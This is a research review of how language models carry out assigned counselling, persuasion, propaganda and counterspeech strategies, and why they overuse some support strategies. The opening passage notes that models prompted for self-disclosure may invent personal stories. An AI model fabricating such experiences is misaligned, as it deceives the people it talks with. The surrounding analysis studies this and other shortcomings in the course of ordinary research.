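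A model told to use self-disclosure can either invent an experience or stay honest and not make the move. Two persuasion strategies have the same problem. Chen and colleagues prompted one with "The Persuader tells a personal story," but a language model has none to tell. In the other, self-modelling, the persuader talks about their own intention to donate. An adherence score counts a convincing invention as a success and an honest refusal as a failure, so an operator who cares about honesty would do better to leave these strategies out of the instructions than to try to raise the score.

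### Moves that are hard to judge

Even experts often disagree about whether a reply contains a particular move. In *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), five licensed psychologists labelled therapist turns from human-led and model-led sessions, using a list of ten moves. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.71 for asking questions and 0.65 for reflecting or validating, but only 0.45 for offering an interpretation, 0.34 for challenging a belief and 0.19 for strengthening the client's own reasons for change. That last move is central to motivational interviewing, but agreement on it is too low for an adherence rate to mean much.

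Baldo and colleagues mainly studied which moves models choose, but one of their results is relevant to whether models can carry out a move. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra on "skill building", in which the therapist teaches or rehearses something such as a breathing exercise. The models did this about as often as the human clinicians when continuing real sessions, but hardly ever when leading sessions from the start. Once a human had begun an exercise, the models carried it on. They therefore seem to neglect skill building mostly because they don't choose it, and a direct instruction might be enough to make them do it.

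### The right mix of moves at the wrong moments

In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model plays three parts: a client, a therapist, and a manager who picks the therapist's strategy for every turn. The manager chooses a reflection, a question or "input", which covers information, advice, affirmations and goal-setting. The therapist then writes a turn that follows the strategy and labels it. Meng and colleagues generated 6,000 conversations this way with GPT-5-Nano and five small open models.

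One could measure execution here by checking each turn against its assigned strategy. The paper's "strategy adherence" score instead compares the overall mix of moves with an ideal of 50% reflections, 25% questions, 20% input and 5% other. If pᵢ is the share of move i in the conversation and qᵢ is its ideal share, the score is

S = exp(−D), where D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A perfect match gives D = 0 and S = 1. A conversation with 60% reflections, 30% questions and 10% input gives D = 0.095 and S = 0.91.

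S does not depend on the order of the moves. Suppose the manager asks for ten reflections, then five questions, four inputs and one "other", and the therapist makes the same twenty moves in reverse order. S would be 1, a perfect score, even though every turn used the wrong strategy.

A model can also score low when it follows its plan well. GPT-5-Nano, OpenChat, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 all scored 80% or 81%, while LLaMA 3.1 8B and Phi-4 scored 53%. LLaMA's conversations contained about one reflection for every ten questions, and Phi-4's about one for every two. Each model was its own manager, so LLaMA and Phi-4 may have faithfully carried out a bad plan.

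Some evidence suggests that the assigned codes changed what the therapist wrote. When Meng and colleagues removed them, GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 80.9% to 64.2%. In an excerpt generated without the codes, a client keeps double-checking their work, and the therapist proposes a rule and a timer. MI counsellors try to avoid this directive style.

The results for finer codes are harder to interpret. Between 58% (Phi-4) and 99% (Qwen 2.5) of the reflections counted as complex. A program compared each reflection with the client's words and counted it as complex unless the two were similar enough. A reply unrelated to the client's statement would therefore count as a complex reflection.

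The share of questions that were open ranged from 6.9% for GPT-5-Nano to 95.2% for Phi-4. Some variation is expected, because a model told to ask "a question" can choose the type. But in the published excerpts, GPT-5-Nano's full system asks questions such as "what's the first thing you'll do?", and the paper describes a question of similar form as open. The 6.9% may therefore reflect how the questions were labelled as much as how the model behaved.

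Model judges are little help in determining whether a model made the move it was told to make. Two experts who rated 120 of the conversations for adherence agreed well with each other (weighted kappa 0.79), but GPT-5-Nano's ratings correlated only weakly with theirs (0.11). In one session, the therapist responded to a client's breathing exercise with "That sounds like a solid plan you're choosing", then with two near-copies. The system labelled all three as reflections, although they mostly praise the plan. The session's adherence rating was 2 out of 5 from humans and 5 from the model judge.

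### Making the move and then adding others

Another of Meng and colleagues' examples shows a common way of following only part of an instruction. The client describes feeling on edge after an argument. The therapist's reply, presented as a reflection, acknowledges how rough that sounds but ends by asking about "one small step" the client could take to calm down. The question breaks an instruction to give only a reflection, and it moves the client on to solutions straight after they have described the problem.

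Many coding rules can't detect whether a model added something to the move it was told to make. In *Beyond Reflection* (2026), a study of text-based counselling, annotators tag each message only with its most important role, so a greeting followed by a question can count simply as an open question. Baldo and colleagues' psychologists instead recorded every move that a turn explicitly made, which is necessary for detecting additions. This kind of labelling is harder, and their average agreement on the human sessions was 0.63.

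Some prompts call for another move in addition to the assigned one. A prompt in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) instructs a simulated supporter to follow the assigned strategy precisely, in no more than 25 words and with at most one question mark. It also recommends a reflection or validation followed by "one small supportive move when appropriate". A model assigned a question will probably validate the client's feelings first, and under that prompt it would be right to do so. When Chen and colleagues put InstructGPT into a live persuasion chatbot, they added an instruction to acknowledge the other person's response before making the prescribed appeal, so that the chatbot would sound more sociable.

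Models also add moves when allowed to. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* tested GPT-5 on ESConv with a method that let it use up to three strategies per turn. GPT-5 matched the human supporter's exact strategies in only 0.67% of turns. About four in five human turns used a single strategy, so picking one of the eight strategies at random would have matched about 10% of turns. GPT-5 most likely used several strategies in nearly every turn. Its replies also differed in length from the human ones by more than twice as much as those of DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-235B.

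Telling the model which move to avoid can help. In Brown and colleagues' early trials, GPT-4 sometimes put a question in its reflections. The researchers added "The reflection must be a statement and not a question" to the prompt, and reviewers accepted every reflection sampled from the final version.

Questions are fairly easy to rule out because they have a visible form. Advice has no such form and can be phrased as a question, like the timer suggestion in Meng and colleagues' excerpt, which begins "Would it help to set". Under the MISC, a suggestion phrased this way can count as a closed question. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to label counsellors' utterances with codes from the MITI. Under the MITI, advice falls under persuasion and an utterance counts as a question only if no other code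 fits it better, so the timer suggestion would probably count as advice. The same reply could then count as following the instruction "give no advice" under the MISC and violating it under the MITI.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hsu and colleagues told their models to leave anything out, so their figures measure only how often replies included the prescribed move. If replies also had to avoid forbidden moves, the rates would be the same or lower. For example, if one in five of InstructGPT's matching replies on emotional support had also contained unwanted advice, its 88% would have fallen to about 70%.

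## Can a model keep to a rhetorical strategy through a whole text?

A counsellor's turn is often a single sentence, so one label can describe all of it. An instruction such as "write this fundraising appeal as a story" applies to a whole text and affects choices that no single sentence shows. The writer has to leave out good material that doesn't suit a story, such as a striking statistic, and arrange the rest into one. The tone also has to last until the final lines, where most appeals ask for money.

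Persuasive texts usually mix techniques, too. A scheme that goes back to Aristotle sorts appeals into logos (reasoning and evidence), pathos (emotion) and ethos (credibility). Under the labelling instructions in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a reply can have several of these labels, for example when it cites statistics and tells a moving personal story. The paper classes "I have been living next to a pipeline since I was a child" as ethos, although the same line could open an emotional story. An instruction to use only emotional appeals therefore excludes much of what a persuasive writer would normally do.

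A lenient check of a whole text requires only one sentence that uses the prescribed technique. A stricter check measures the share of sentences that use it, and the strictest fails the text if any sentence uses a forbidden technique.

### A story that turns into a pitch

Suppose a night shelter tells a model to write a short appeal for donations using only narrative. In the invented appeal below, a sentence counts as narrative if it tells what happened to a particular person, and as statistics if it gives a number about a group. It counts as exhortation if it encourages someone to act or think in a particular way, which is how *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) defines a "call".

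| | Sentence | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sam slept in his car for most of November. | Narrative |
| 2 | On the coldest night he drove to our shelter and sat outside for an hour before ringing the bell. | Narrative |
| 3 | Ruth, one of our volunteers, gave him soup and asked no questions. | Narrative |
| 4 | He was one of 212 people who came to us last winter. | Statistics |
| 5 | Ruth mentioned that a bed cost £18 a night, and Sam wrote the figure on his hand. | Narrative |
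| 6 | By March he had a job and a room of his own. | Narrative |
| 7 | Nobody should have to sleep in a car in winter. | Exhortation |
| 8 | Please give today, so that Ruth can open the door to the next person who rings. | Exhortation |

Sentence 4 is easy to miss because it starts with Sam, but it adds a fact about the shelter's guests in general. "Every other bed was taken when he arrived" would suggest the same demand without leaving the story. Sentence 5 describes something that happened, but it contains a price, so a program that searched for digits would wrongly flag it. Sentence 7 tells readers what to think, although it contains no command.

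The appeal passes the lenient check, and five of its eight sentences (63%) are narrative. It fails the strictest check because of sentences 4, 7 and 8. The shelter may accept sentence 8, since the appeal needs to ask for money. The rule "narrative only, except for a closing request" would allow that sentence but still exclude sentences 4 and 7.

Marking sentences one at a time can also miss a problem with the whole text. Eight one-sentence stories about eight different guests would each count as narrative, but together they would read more like a survey.

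### Asking for propaganda

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, tested how models handle two opposite styles on the same subjects. They extracted short thesis statements from 1,000 news articles and had three models write propaganda and neutral news from them. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3, all of which now have successors. They told the models to write propaganda with an extreme viewpoint, one-sided facts, bold claims and a passionate, urgent tone, and to present all viewpoints evenly in the neutral news.

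One classifier then labeled each article as propaganda or not. Others checked each sentence for particular techniques, including flag-waving, which means appealing to national or group feeling. Jose and colleagues dropped a classifier for "doubt" because it agreed poorly with human annotators. The lower rows of the table compare how often each technique appeared in propaganda written by the models and by humans.

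| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged propaganda when asked for propaganda | 99% | 77% | 99% |
| Judged propaganda when asked for neutral news | 0% | 14.4% | 24.5% |
| Loaded language | more than humans | more | more |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | more | more | more |
| Flag-waving | 3 times as much | more | more |
| Appeal to fear | 4 times as much | no clear difference | twice as much |
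| Name-calling | about the same | about a third | about half |

The models mostly wrote in the requested style, though Llama and Mistral sometimes wrote propaganda when asked for neutral news. Three annotators checked 200 of Llama's articles, which allows the correction for a judge's errors that Lee and colleagues recommend. The correction changes Llama's 77% to between 74% and 79%, and its 14.4% to between 5% and 15%, depending on which annotator is treated as correct.

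The prompt did not name any of the propaganda techniques in the table. Given this same prompt, GPT-4o used far more appeals to fear than Llama, and Llama used much less name-calling than either of the other models. These differences are good evidence that each model has its own tendencies when writing propaganda.

The comparison with human writers is weaker evidence of habit. The human writers had not been told to be urgent and bold, and those instructions probably encourage loaded language and exaggeration. The figures are counts per article, so a difference in length could also affect them. The flag-waving classifier makes mistakes too. It flagged a sentence about "praying for our state" after an earthquake, and its agreement with the annotators (weighted kappa) was only 0.40 to 0.49.

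Jose and colleagues tried a general ban by adding a system instruction to be factual and produce no propaganda before the request for propaganda. The classifier still judged 99% of GPT-4o's articles to be propaganda, so the ban made no visible difference. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the original request. Jose and colleagues did not test whether a model can drop one technique and keep the rest, which an operator would need to know if they wanted a passionate article without appeals to fear.

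### Training the style away

Jose and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to stop writing propaganda. They built pairs of articles on the same thesis, one neutral and one propagandistic, and compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the neutral articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the neutral article in each pair more probable relative to the propagandistic one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both at once. The researchers asked each version of the model to write propaganda on 250 new theses.

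| Llama 3.1 8B | Judged propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

All three methods worked and the system instruction did not, though Jose and colleagues tried the instruction on a different model. When annotators checked 50 ORPO articles, one judged 49 to be free of propaganda and another judged all 50 to be.

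The DPO and SFT versions used about the same number of techniques, but the classifier labeled twice as many of the DPO articles as propaganda. So counting techniques isn't enough to tell whether an article is propaganda. An article can be propaganda mainly because of the facts it leaves out, and a search for loaded words and name-calling would miss that.

Fine-tuning was meant to make Llama worse at following the instruction it received, and it did. It also reduced Llama's use of all the techniques together, so the result doesn't show that training can remove appeals to fear while keeping the argument strong.

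### Strengthening and weakening a text

Earlier work had found that models are better at making text sound less persuasive than at making it sound more persuasive. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B rewrite short texts to sound more or less persuasive at a similar length. The texts came from news, clickbait, Reddit debates, US presidential debates and charity-persuasion dialogues. Three annotators compared each of 2,697 rewrites with its original and chose the text with the more persuasive language.

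The annotators' majority choice matched the instruction well for every model and every source when the instruction was to weaken the text. Agreement was lower for all three models when the instruction was to strengthen it, and was no better than chance on the Reddit debates. The charity dialogues were the main exception.

One likely reason is that Pauli and colleagues deliberately picked texts that were already persuasive, which left more room to weaken them than to strengthen them. Another is that the models toned texts down even when asked for a neutral paraphrase, which would make strengthening them harder. Annotators gave Llama 3's neutral paraphrases an average score of 1.13 on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive scores mean the original sounds more persuasive.

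A role in the system prompt could change how persuasive the paraphrases were. When Pauli and colleagues told Llama 3 that it was a tabloid journalist, its neutral paraphrases tended to be more persuasive than the originals, according to a scoring model trained on the annotators' judgements. An operator who assigns a role and asks only for a paraphrase may therefore change a text's rhetoric unintentionally.

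### Emotional and rational arguments

In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) told twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to change someone's mind with either emotional or rational arguments. The topics included the death penalty and climate change. They compared the results using LIWC, a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words in categories such as sadness or certainty.

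Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues found that emotional prompts produced more emotional words, but also more words in most of the categories they had chosen as signs of rational persuasion. They conclude that emotional prompts can still lead to complex rational arguments.

The word counts only weakly support that conclusion. One of the "rational" categories covers all-or-none words such as "never" and "always", which are common in heated appeals. Words about causes are a better sign of reasoning, and only the two Llama models used more of them under emotional prompts than under the others. Word counts also can't distinguish describing anger from trying to provoke it. Anger words were more common under rational prompts than under emotional ones, perhaps because a calm argument about the death penalty still has to mention unpleasant things.

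Four researchers also read 517 of the responses and marked which of six principles of social influence each one used. Models told to be rational relied mainly on authority ("experts agree") and social proof ("most people already do this"). *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* classifies citing an authority as ethos, so by its definitions models told to use rational arguments often appealed to credibility. The researchers did not judge whether each response was emotional or rational overall, so the study does not report how often the models followed the instruction.

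Models tend to favour logical appeals when nobody prescribes a technique. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) reports on 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' ordinary turns, compared with 22.6% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit. When the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible, the figure rose to 77.4%. This tendency probably works against an instruction to use only stories or emotion.

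Some habits involve sentence structure more than the type of appeal. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counted an average of 7.13 tricolons (groups of three parallel phrases) in each model-written text and 3.73 in texts by human experts. The model-written texts had fewer rhetorical questions, averaging 2.28 compared with the experts' 5.55. An operator who asks a model to argue plainly from evidence could get the right evidence in a more ornamental style than they wanted.

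### Stories, facts and moral values

Counting factual claims shows more directly whether a strategy has changed the material a model uses. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models discuss political issues with UK adults under one of eight prompts. These included instructions to provide facts and evidence, to tell stories, and to use moral reframing, which means arguing from values the listener already holds. GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers each counted the checkable claims, and their counts correlated at 0.87.

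The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made an average of more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with each of the other prompts, even the one instructing it only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt clearly changed the content of the conversations. The counts are less useful for checking whether the model followed the storytelling prompt, because a conversation with fewer than 10 checkable claims could still include several statistics, and one with none might not contain a story.

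A text's vocabulary is an even less reliable sign of the technique it uses. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, had GPT-4, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B write attacks on 972 press releases from US government agencies and laboratories. For each release, each model wrote a long and a short attack with each of 23 named techniques, which made 134,136 texts in total. They analysed the texts with a dictionary of words linked to five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

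In GPT-4's appeals to authority, words linked to authority made up 42% of the moral vocabulary, compared with an average of 26% across all 23 techniques. The figures were 26% and 27% for Gemma 2, and 25% and 24% for Llama 3.1, so naming the technique made almost no difference to this measure for these two models. They may still have followed the instruction, because a text can appeal to authority by quoting a retired general without using words such as "duty" or "obey".

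Moral reframing is harder to check than an appeal to authority, because the argument has to use a moral value and that value has to suit the audience. An argument for clean air that stresses purity might count as reframing for one reader but not for another. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by El Baff and colleagues in which models rewrote weak arguments to suit liberal or conservative worldviews. The rewrites received higher effectiveness ratings than the originals. But a rewrite could get a higher rating just by being clearer, so the ratings don't show whether the model used the right values.

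### Replies to hate speech

Counterspeech means replying to a hateful post to challenge it instead of removing it. *PANDA* (2025), which introduces a Chinese counterspeech dataset, lists strategies such as presenting facts, questioning the post's logic, using humour, denouncing the hate and supporting the people it targets. Researchers classify these strategies differently, and *Echoes of Norms* (2026) warns that this makes results hard to compare.

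Suppose someone posts, "People who move here only want handouts." The reply "Most of them have jobs" states a fact, while "What makes you think that?" questions the claim. "Did you know that most of them have jobs?" is phrased as a question but supplies the same fact. "Can you hear how cruel that sounds?" is also phrased as a question, but it denounces the post.

*On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs* (2024) compared three ways of prompting ChatGPT and older models such as GPT-2 for particular types of counterspeech. Experts on hate speech rated the quality of replies from 1 to 5, and an automatic counterspeech score correlated at 0.45 with their ratings. Neither measure tests whether a reply is of the requested type, so a reply that denounces the post could score well on both even if the prompt asked for humour.

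Examples in a prompt can make it harder for a model to follow a named strategy. For *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025), researchers gave models a hateful comment and a named strategy, sometimes after several worked examples. When they included examples, they told the model to write in the same style. If the examples use denunciation but the named strategy is empathy, a model could imitate the examples closely and fail to follow the strategy.

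Models also often lack the context they need to carry out a strategy well. According to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), most systems work mainly from the toxic message and make little use of its author or the surrounding conversation. A model given only one post can't tell whether someone has already raised the fact it is about to cite and had it dismissed.

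"Empathy" is an especially ambiguous instruction. It could mean supporting the people a post attacks, speaking gently to the person who wrote it, or encouraging the writer to imagine how those people feel. "I'm sorry anyone has to read this about themselves" fits the first meaning, and "It sounds as if you're worried about money" fits the second.

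## Why do models choose some strategies too often when left to choose?

An operator can't plan every move of a conversation in advance, so many systems give the model a list of strategies and let it choose. Models then tend to use a few strategies more often than the situations call for, which is called *preference bias*. For instance, the models in Poungpeth and colleagues' study relied heavily on logical appeals when nobody told them how to persuade. Most research on the bias concerns emotional support and builds on Kang and colleagues' work.

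They tested GPT-4, ChatGPT (the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) and Meta's LLaMA 2 70B on 4,833 supporter turns from ESConv. All three picked affirmation and reassurance most often.

| Share of turns | Human supporters | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation and reassurance | 17.9% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| Question | 16.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.6% |
| Providing suggestions | 16.1% | 20.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
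| Self-disclosure | 12.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Reflection of feelings | 12.0% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Information | 11.9% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 7.4% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Others | 5.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.7% |

GPT-4 matched the human supporter's choice in 22.1% of turns. A model that picked affirmation every single time would have matched 17.9%.

### Measuring proficiency and bias

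For their main tests, Kang and colleagues cut ESConv conversations off after 5 to 15 turns and assigned each resulting item to the stage that most of the strategies around it belong to. This gave 549 test items for exploration, 524 for comforting and 816 for action. Human supporters asked a question in 24.8% of exploration items but only 7.0% of action items, while suggestions rose from 8.4% to 24.4%. A model that offers reassurance at every stage should therefore do worst at exploration.

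The first score, *proficiency* or Q, measures how well the model's choices match the recorded ones. For each strategy, precision is the share of the model's uses that match the human choice, and recall is the share of the human uses that the model reproduces. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Q is the plain average of the eight strategies' F1 scores (the "macro F1"), multiplied by 100. Rare strategies therefore count as much as common ones, so "Others" makes up only 2.6% of the test items but has an eighth of the weight in Q.

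The second score, *preference bias* or B, uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players from the results of their games. Each time the model picks strategy i where the human used strategy j, i "wins" a contest against j. Every strategy gets a strength p, and the probability that i beats j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the strengths that make the observed results most probable satisfy

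pᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ pⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)] ÷ Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

A program sets every p to 1, applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle, and rescales them so that their average is 1. B is their standard deviation, where N is the number of strategies:

B = √( Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1)² / N )

Suppose there are only two strategies, affirmation and question. The model affirms 30 times where the human asked a question, and asks a question 10 times where the human affirmed. The model chooses affirmation in 30 of these 40 disagreements, so affirmation's strength is three times that of question. Rescaled to average 1, the strengths are 1.5 and 0.5. Each differs from the average by 0.5, so B = 0.5.

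With eight strategies, GPT-4's strengths were 4.26 for affirmation and 0.11 for question. According to the fitted model, when GPT-4 confuses the two, it picks affirmation about 97% of the time. Its B was 1.35, compared with a maximum of √(N − 1), or 2.65 here, which occurs when a single strategy has all the strength.

Correct choices cancel out of the formula, so B depends only on the model's mistakes. A model that picked strategies at random but in the same proportions as the human supporters would have a B of about 0. So a low B is a good sign only if Q is reasonably high.

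As expected, GPT-4 scored lower on the exploration items (11.2) than on comforting (20.4) or action (21.0). These scores are F1 averages that weight each strategy by how often it occurs. Across eight models, the correlation between how strongly a model favoured a strategy and how well it scored on that strategy ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a model that rarely picks a strategy will have low recall for it.

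### What reduced the bias in ChatGPT and LLaMA 2

Kang and colleagues then tried six ways of improving the choice of strategy. Three used only the model itself, which rewrote its first reply, criticised the reply before rewriting it, or described the help-seeker's state of mind before choosing a strategy. The other three added outside help: inferences from COMET (a separate model of everyday common sense), four worked examples, or a strategy planner.

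| | ChatGPT: Q | ChatGPT: B | LLaMA 2 70B: Q | LLaMA 2 70B: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 13.5 | 1.38 | 14.6 | 0.47 |
| Rewriting its reply | 13.4 | 1.60 | 13.2 | 0.59 |
| Criticising, then rewriting | 12.4 | 1.53 | 13.2 | 0.55 |
| Describing the help-seeker's state first | 9.6 | 1.56 | 12.7 | 0.53 |
| Common-sense inferences | 12.8 | 0.95 | 14.5 | 0.51 |
| Four worked examples | 16.9 | 0.82 | 15.1 | 0.44 |
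| Fine-tuned planner | 21.1 | 0.36 | 21.1 | 0.36 |

(The "unaided" LLaMA 2 had two worked examples in its prompt, because open models often strayed from the required format without them.)

Self-correction made both scores worse for both models. When ChatGPT revised its replies several times, its preference for the strategies it already favoured grew with each round, and its preference for the others weakened. This is presumably because a model applies the same preferences when it reviews a reply as when it writes one.

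Worked examples helped ChatGPT, lowering its B from 1.38 with no examples to 0.82 with four. With sixteen examples, B rose back to 1.14 because ChatGPT began to overuse "Others". The choice of strategies demonstrated in the examples made little difference.

The planner was a LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on ESConv to choose the next strategy. ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 70B have identical scores in the last row because the same planner chose the strategies for both, and Q and B measure only those choices. Any other model writing the replies would also have scored 21.1 and 0.36, even if it ignored the planner's instructions.

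A Q of 21.1 is still low. Random choice scored 12.2, and the best of the four planners that Kang and colleagues trained scored 21.9. A score near 100 is unrealistic because several strategies can suit the same moment. But the planner reduced the bias much more than it improved the match with human choices.

Crowd workers preferred ChatGPT's replies with the planner to its unaided replies in 61.1% of comparisons, and the unaided replies in 25.0%. But they also preferred the replies that ChatGPT had criticised and rewritten to the unaided ones, by 50.5% to 24.5%, even though the rewritten replies had worse Q and B. The planner more clearly helped ChatGPT avoid bad replies. Workers gave a failing score to 16.7% of unaided replies, 17.4% of replies rewritten after self-criticism, 8.0% of replies with the planner, and 3.8% of replies with the human supporter's own strategy.

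### Newer models still have a narrower repertoire

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, compares people with more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For each of 300 conversations based on ESConv, all 16 models and three of the 12 people wrote the supporter's next turn. A language model then labelled which of 15 strategies each reply used. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (average F1 of 0.86).

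For each group of writers, the researchers calculated the share of replies that used each of the 15 strategies, then the standard deviation of those shares. If a group used every strategy equally often, the standard deviation would be 0.

| | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Gap between most and least used strategy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16.3 | 60.3 |
| GPT models | 20.8 | 80.1 |
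| Llama models | 21.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude models | 22.9 | 80.3 |

People also had favourites, since their gap of 60 points means they used at least one strategy in more than 60% of their replies. The models mostly relied on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. When the help-seeker was hostile, they tended to repeat reassurance and problem-solving, while people more often named the tension or set a boundary. However, only 20 of the conversations involved a hostile help-seeker.

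Some of the difference between people and models probably comes from the set-up. The models' system prompt included an instruction to acknowledge feelings, which makes acknowledgement more common, while the people were instructed to write naturally and respect boundaries. The models also ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, and this removes much of the variety in its responses. Responses from twelve people will also vary more than responses from one model.

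*HEART* measures how evenly writers use the strategies, not whether they pick the one a human picked, so these figures are not comparable with B. Uneven use can be appropriate, and human judges still preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons with a person's reply, and the person's in 35.8%.

### Does the model lack the right knowledge?

*Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the bias to situations where the model doesn't know which strategy is right. It draws on research into factual questions, where models often confidently invent answers when they don't know the real ones. The paper suggests that a model that doesn't know how to respond to a help-seeker likewise falls back confidently on a familiar strategy.

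They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA 3.1 8B, on Kang and colleagues' test items. Without help, the models had B scores of 2.22 and 2.34, close to the maximum of 2.65. Their Q scores, 8.1 and 7.6, were below what Kang and colleagues got from random choice. Self-criticism lowered B to 1.16 and 1.36, although it had raised B in ChatGPT. One possible reason is that these two models started so close to the maximum that their bias could hardly get worse.

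To measure a model's knowledge, Zhou and colleagues had it answer each training conversation ten times, with a different worked example in the prompt each time. They labeled a conversation "highly known" if all ten answers used the recorded strategy, "weakly known" if only some did, and "unknown" if none did.

They then fine-tuned the models either on all the conversations or on the weakly known ones only.

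| | Q | B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all conversations | 22.1 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, weakly known only | 20.9 | 1.22 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, all conversations | 21.8 | 1.30 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, weakly known only | 18.1 | 1.11 |

Training on the weakly known conversations reduced bias but also proficiency. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop in proficiency to the smaller number of examples. They also used the three categories to design a reward for reinforcement learning, which improved both bias and proficiency compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

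The experiment shows that the choice of training examples affects the bias, but it is weaker evidence that missing knowledge causes the bias, because it measures knowledge by agreement with one human's choice. Suppose a model always picks affirmation. Every conversation where the human affirmed would count as highly known, and every other conversation as unknown. The model would seem to lack knowledge in those other conversations even if something else caused its bias.

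Selecting the weakly known conversations also removes those where the model's favourite strategy was reliably right, which probably changes the mix of strategies in the training data. A comparison with an equally small training set with the original mix would help separate the effect of this change from the effect of training on weakly known conversations.

Knowing what the strategies mean evidently doesn't prevent the bias. In *SweetieChat*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o detailed definitions and examples of the strategies and had it choose which to use in 100 support conversations. It still mostly chose to offer hope, reassure and make suggestions. If GPT-4o lacked knowledge, it was probably knowledge of when to use each strategy.

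Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on ExTES, a set of conversations written by ChatGPT with 16 strategies, and the results show that a very high B doesn't indicate how lopsided a model's choices were. Qwen2.5-7B had a B of 3.87, the maximum for 16 strategies, even though it used more than one strategy. Its Q was 13.6, and a model that always picks the same strategy can't have a Q above 6.25. B reaches its maximum whenever one strategy wins every contest it takes part in, even if the model uses others as well.

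### Training data and preference tuning

Another possible cause is the models' training data. Ye and colleagues count questions as the most common strategy in ESConv, at 20.7%, and reassurance at 15.4%, so simple imitation of ESConv would not explain why so many models favour reassurance. The far larger body of text used in a model's original training might contain more reassurance, but this is hard to check. Kang and colleagues say the causes are difficult to establish even for open models.

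There is better evidence about the data used in fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues trained their planner on equal numbers of examples of each strategy, while Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the ordinary ESConv training set. On the same test items, all three had almost the same proficiency (a Q of 21 or 22), but the planner's bias (B) was 0.36, compared with 1.30 and 1.79 for the other two. This suggests that balanced examples reduce the bias, though it isn't a controlled test because the underlying models also differed.

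Researchers most readily point to preference tuning, which trains models on comparisons between replies. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared four models with human therapists in MI sessions. GPT-4 offered solutions to clients' problems 31.9 percentage points more often than the average therapist, and even Llama 2 13B did so 8.5 points more often. All four models also offered solutions more often than the therapists in low-quality sessions. Chiu and colleagues think preference tuning is a likely reason, because it rewards models for solving users' problems and giving advice, but they did not test this.

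*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) also provides some indirect evidence for this. It finds that in PRISM and UltraFeedback, two datasets used for preference tuning, the preferred replies were more positive in tone than the rejected ones. But a positive tone is not a strategy, and a warmly worded question would also count as positive. The analysis also doesn't show how training on these datasets affected any particular model.

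A direct test would compare the same model before and after preference tuning. Kang and colleagues' results include a similar comparison, although they don't present it as such. They tested the original LLaMA 2 70B, trained only to predict text, and Tulu, the same model after further training on instructions with sample answers. When each was given two worked examples, LLaMA 2 had a B of 0.47 and Tulu had a B of 0.90.

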